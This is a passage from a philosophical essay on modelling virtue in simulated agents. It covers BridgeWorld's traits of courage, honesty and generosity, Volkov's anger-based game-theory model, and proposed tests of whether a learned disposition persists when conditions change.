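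Another reply is that modellers can choose any names they like, but some names fit better than others. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, points out that people can call anything a model of anything, but that the parts of a good model match the parts of the real phenomenon. By this standard, "courage" is the best of BridgeWorld's three names, because the trait concerns danger, can lead to the agent's death, and an agent can have too much or too little of it. "Honesty" requires no sacrifice from the speaker, so it is closer to a willingness to pass on information. "Generosity" fits worst, since the agent ignores both what it can spare and what the beggar needs.

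Stenseke's own later work makes the naming problem look more serious. In the thesis, he describes four steps in building a moral machine, each of which leaves room for interpretation:

1. The builders settle on one reading of a moral theory.
2. They decide how that reading should guide decisions.
3. They turn the decisions into an algorithm.
4. They put the algorithm to work in a particular environment.

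A community and its engineers may agree completely about the first two steps and still end up with a robot that fails to reflect the community's morality. BridgeWorld's designer writes that the project taught him how seemingly minor technical details can determine whether a system works well or fails entirely. The apparent flaw in BridgeWorld's printed learning rule for courage is one such detail. A run is therefore evidence about one particular program, and calling its agents virtuous explains only part of what happened.

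### Virtues that never meet

Because each request in BridgeWorld involves only one virtue, its agents never face a conflict between virtues. Stenseke rightly notes that deontologists have a similar problem when moral rules clash, but the comparison doesn't help much, because part of the appeal of virtue ethics was that practical wisdom would handle the cases that rules can't.

A small change to BridgeWorld would bring honesty into conflict with concern for another agent's life. Suppose that agents could stay at home, that half of those who cross the bridge to the food now fall in, and that a well-fed agent asks for directions on the last day before the food moves. Telling it where the food is would be honest, but the agent would be safer at home. A sensible person would name the island and add a warning, which is both honest and kind. BridgeWorld's agent can only tell the truth or lie. If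 its honesty is above zero, it sends the other agent to the bridge, whatever its other traits. Practical wisdom involves thinking of options as well as weighing them, and the program doesn't let its agents do either.

Ghasemi and Crowley suggest two ways to fill the gap. One is to give a learning agent a separate reward for each virtue, so that conflicts between the virtues stay visible. If one policy scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and another scores 6 for both, neither is better on both virtues. The method keeps both policies as candidates and leaves the designer to choose between them, although that choice should be made through practical wisdom.

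Their other suggestion is a layered agent. A guard first blocks any action that breaks a strict rule. A "router" then chooses between a policy based on virtue and one based on consequences, depending on the situation, and learns how to choose by interacting with other agents. Ghasemi and Crowley present the design as a conceptual framework and leave open whether a system can switch effectively between the two policies. They also ask whether every such method ends up reducing all ethical guidance to one number to maximise. If that is unavoidable, they write, it may be a structural limitation of standard reinforcement learning and not just of particular algorithms.

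Stenseke's doubts go further. In *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023), he argues that machines lack, "currently and in the foreseeable future", the resources that would justify building them from a moral theory at all. His thesis lists three of these resources:

- the kind of thinking that a given theory relies on, such as an understanding of cause and effect for a consequentialist
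- the flexibility to consider more than one moral theory
- the ability to work out what others believe and want

BridgeWorld's agents have no friends or promises to take into account, and they treat everyone alike. Stenseke came to think that moral agents have to respond to the expectations and obligations of a particular social setting, and that people rightly expect things of a close friend that they wouldn't expect of a stranger.

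His claim about the foreseeable future is less secure. In GovSim's lake scenario, language models discuss each agent's goals, and in one run they persuaded a greedy newcomer to take less. That suggests some ability to reason about others, but it doesn't show that they can judge which virtue a situation calls for.

### Morality as a solution to cooperation problems

Stenseke designed BridgeWorld around an idea he quotes from the philosopher Derek Leben, that morality emerged "in response to the problem of enforcing cooperative behavior among self-interested ...". He warns that this explanation leaves out capacities such as empathy, and cultural norms that involve guilt, shame or justice. If he is right, a population that cooperates and survives may still lack part of morality.

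Philosophers have argued about the same problem in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when agents adopt whatever has done well. The standard example is a game in which two players each demand 3, 5 or 7 slices of a ten-slice cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than ten. In an even mix of the three strategies, players who demand 3 always get it. Those who demand 5 average 3.3, because they get nothing when paired with someone who demands 7, and those who demand 7 average only 2.3. The fair demand, 5, spreads, and from most starting mixes it takes over the population. Brian Skyrms and others took such results as a partial explanation of why people value fairness.

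Volkov reviews the objections and tries to answer them. Justin D'Arms complained that the modellers never said what they meant by morality. He added that their models make guilt look unnecessary, since agents who demand too much could learn to stop by noticing what they lose. J. McKenzie Alexander, who had built many such models, came to think that no model of this kind could do better. He wanted to know why people really punish wrongdoers, and a model can show only why they act as if they were punishing. Volkov illustrates the point with an imaginary world whose inhabitants recite their strategies each morning and follow them because they benefit from doing so. They have no morality, but they behave exactly like moral people, and the models fit them just as well.

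Volkov chooses a definition of morality that a program can represent. He uses emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as guilt and anger. Like many psychologists, he defines an emotion by its function. Anger, for example, is a response to unfair treatment that makes a person more likely to confront whoever was responsible.

He placed 200 agents on a network to show that this can be done, and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Only some of the agents could get angry. When a neighbour defects against one of these, it loses some points for the hurt and may then punish the defector. The punisher loses 0.5 points and the defector loses 2, but the punisher also gains points for satisfaction. With the hurt set at 1 point and the satisfaction at 2, an angry cooperator and an ordinary defector score as follows.

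| What the angry cooperator does | Its own score | Defector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it go | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 |
| Punishes | 1 − 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The defector would have earned 3 by cooperating, so defecting earns less than cooperating once angry agents punish more than half the time. In 100 runs with these settings, cooperators of both types survived together. With the hurt set at 0.1 and the satisfaction at 1.5, the angry type survived as a mix of cooperators and defectors.

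Volkov counts that last population as completely moral, including the defectors, which is the most important difference from earlier models. He looks for morality in a mechanism that influences an agent's choice but doesn't determine it. He compares the defectors to people under a dictatorship who inform on their neighbours and feel terrible about it. These people behave badly, but they haven't lost their moral sense.

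Without the points for hurt and for the pleasure of revenge, a victim that punishes ends up with 0.5 points and one that doesn't ends up with 1. Punishing benefits the victim immediately only because Volkov counted that pleasure as points. Agents in his model switch types by comparing average payoffs. If those averages include the pleasure, as they seem to, the number he chose for it helps determine whether anger survives. Volkov calls the model "woefully bad" as an account of anger and offers it only to show that such a model is possible.

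Volkov also concedes that evolutionary models are of little help to anyone who thinks the most important part of morality is how an emotion feels, and that a critic can always say a psychopath might have learned to imitate the angry type. He replies that this reading becomes less natural as the mechanism becomes more detailed and realistic. That seems right up to a point, but complexity alone can't settle the question, because a skilful imitator might be just as complicated.

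BridgeWorld doesn't meet Volkov's standard. Given the stream level, an agent's courage completely determines what it does. No islander feels drawn to help and then refuses, and none regrets a lie. Lasquety-Reyes's foragers come closer, since hunger can overcome a lesson they have already learned. Volkov's argument therefore shows that simulations could represent part of morality, but BridgeWorld lacks the kind of separate mechanism he requires.

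### Testing whether a trait lasts

A firm character is the condition of Aristotle's that an experiment can test most directly. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that researchers should treat a virtue as a habit that persists when circumstances change, and should measure how much of it remains, which they call disposition retention. They propose two kinds of change: an incentive flip, in which behaviour that used to benefit the agent now harms it, and a partner swap, which puts the agent among different agents. Their paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments, but the idea would be easy to test in BridgeWorld.

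An experimenter could train a praise/blame population in the usual way and then copy some of its agents. The copies shouldn't die, reproduce or copy exemplars during the test, or the results would mix one agent's character with changes in the population. Each copy would answer the same list of requests before and after the change. Ghasemi and Crowley give no formula for retention, but a simple one would divide the share of virtuous answers after the change by the share before it. The experimenter should count requests rather than days, because an agent that nobody asks for directions would seem honest every day without having had a chance to lie.

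Under the published learning rule, if incentives flip and others begin to blame gifts, each gift would lower the giver's generosity by 0.1. An agent that starts at +0.95 would therefore give ten more times and then stop. Retention would be perfect at first and then fall suddenly to zero, and no agent would give much more than ten times after the flip.

With learning switched off, the agent would pass the test perfectly, but only because it would keep giving whatever changed. A fair test therefore needs a third change that a wise agent should respond to, such as the safer water described earlier.

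| Change | What good character seems to require | Agent with learning switched off | Agent that learns from praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others blame gifts and truthful answers | Carry on | Carries on | Stops after about ten answers at most |
| Selfish agents replace all its neighbours | Keep helping, perhaps with more care about whom | Carries on | Carries on unless the newcomers blame it |
| Failed rescuers swim ashore half the time | Become somewhat bolder | Stays the same | Becomes bolder, but would have done so anyway |

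Neither agent passes all three tests. The partner swap is also too easy, because islanders don't remember who helped whom and so can't treat partners differently. It would be informative only if the agents could recognise one another.

To apply the incentive flip to other designs, the experimenter must first decide which numbers are temptations and which belong to the agent's character. Tennant and colleagues' kind agent ignores game points, so it stays kind whatever happens to them, but it would turn unkind if someone reversed its kindness reward. For the affinity-based immigration officer, retention depends mostly on λ, the strength of the pull towards the model policy, so the test would largely measure a number the designer chose.

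The scores also could not be used to rank designs from different simulations. Stenseke once hoped to develop benchmarks for moral machines, like the standard tests used for image recognition, but concluded that morality does not lend itself to this kind of measurement. He argues that machines built from different theories for different environments can't be compared directly. Retention scores are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent in the same world.

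Even a well-designed test would resolve only some of the objections. It would be most useful for distinguishing between causes that can produce the same behaviour, because a fixed rule, a learned trait and a calculation respond differently when conditions change. It would also provide evidence of how firm the agent's character is, but not of whether the agent chooses an act for its own sake. The objection that the simulations leave out parts of moral character would remain unless the experimenter added situations in which virtues conflict.

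The test would not answer the other three objections. A trait may last even if it is valuable only for its results, so the charge of consequentialism remains. Lasting cooperation may still be only part of morality. The naming problem also remains, because the test applies to any trait. A selfish agent with learning switched off would get a perfect score for retention, because it would keep refusing beggars even after everyone began to praise giving.
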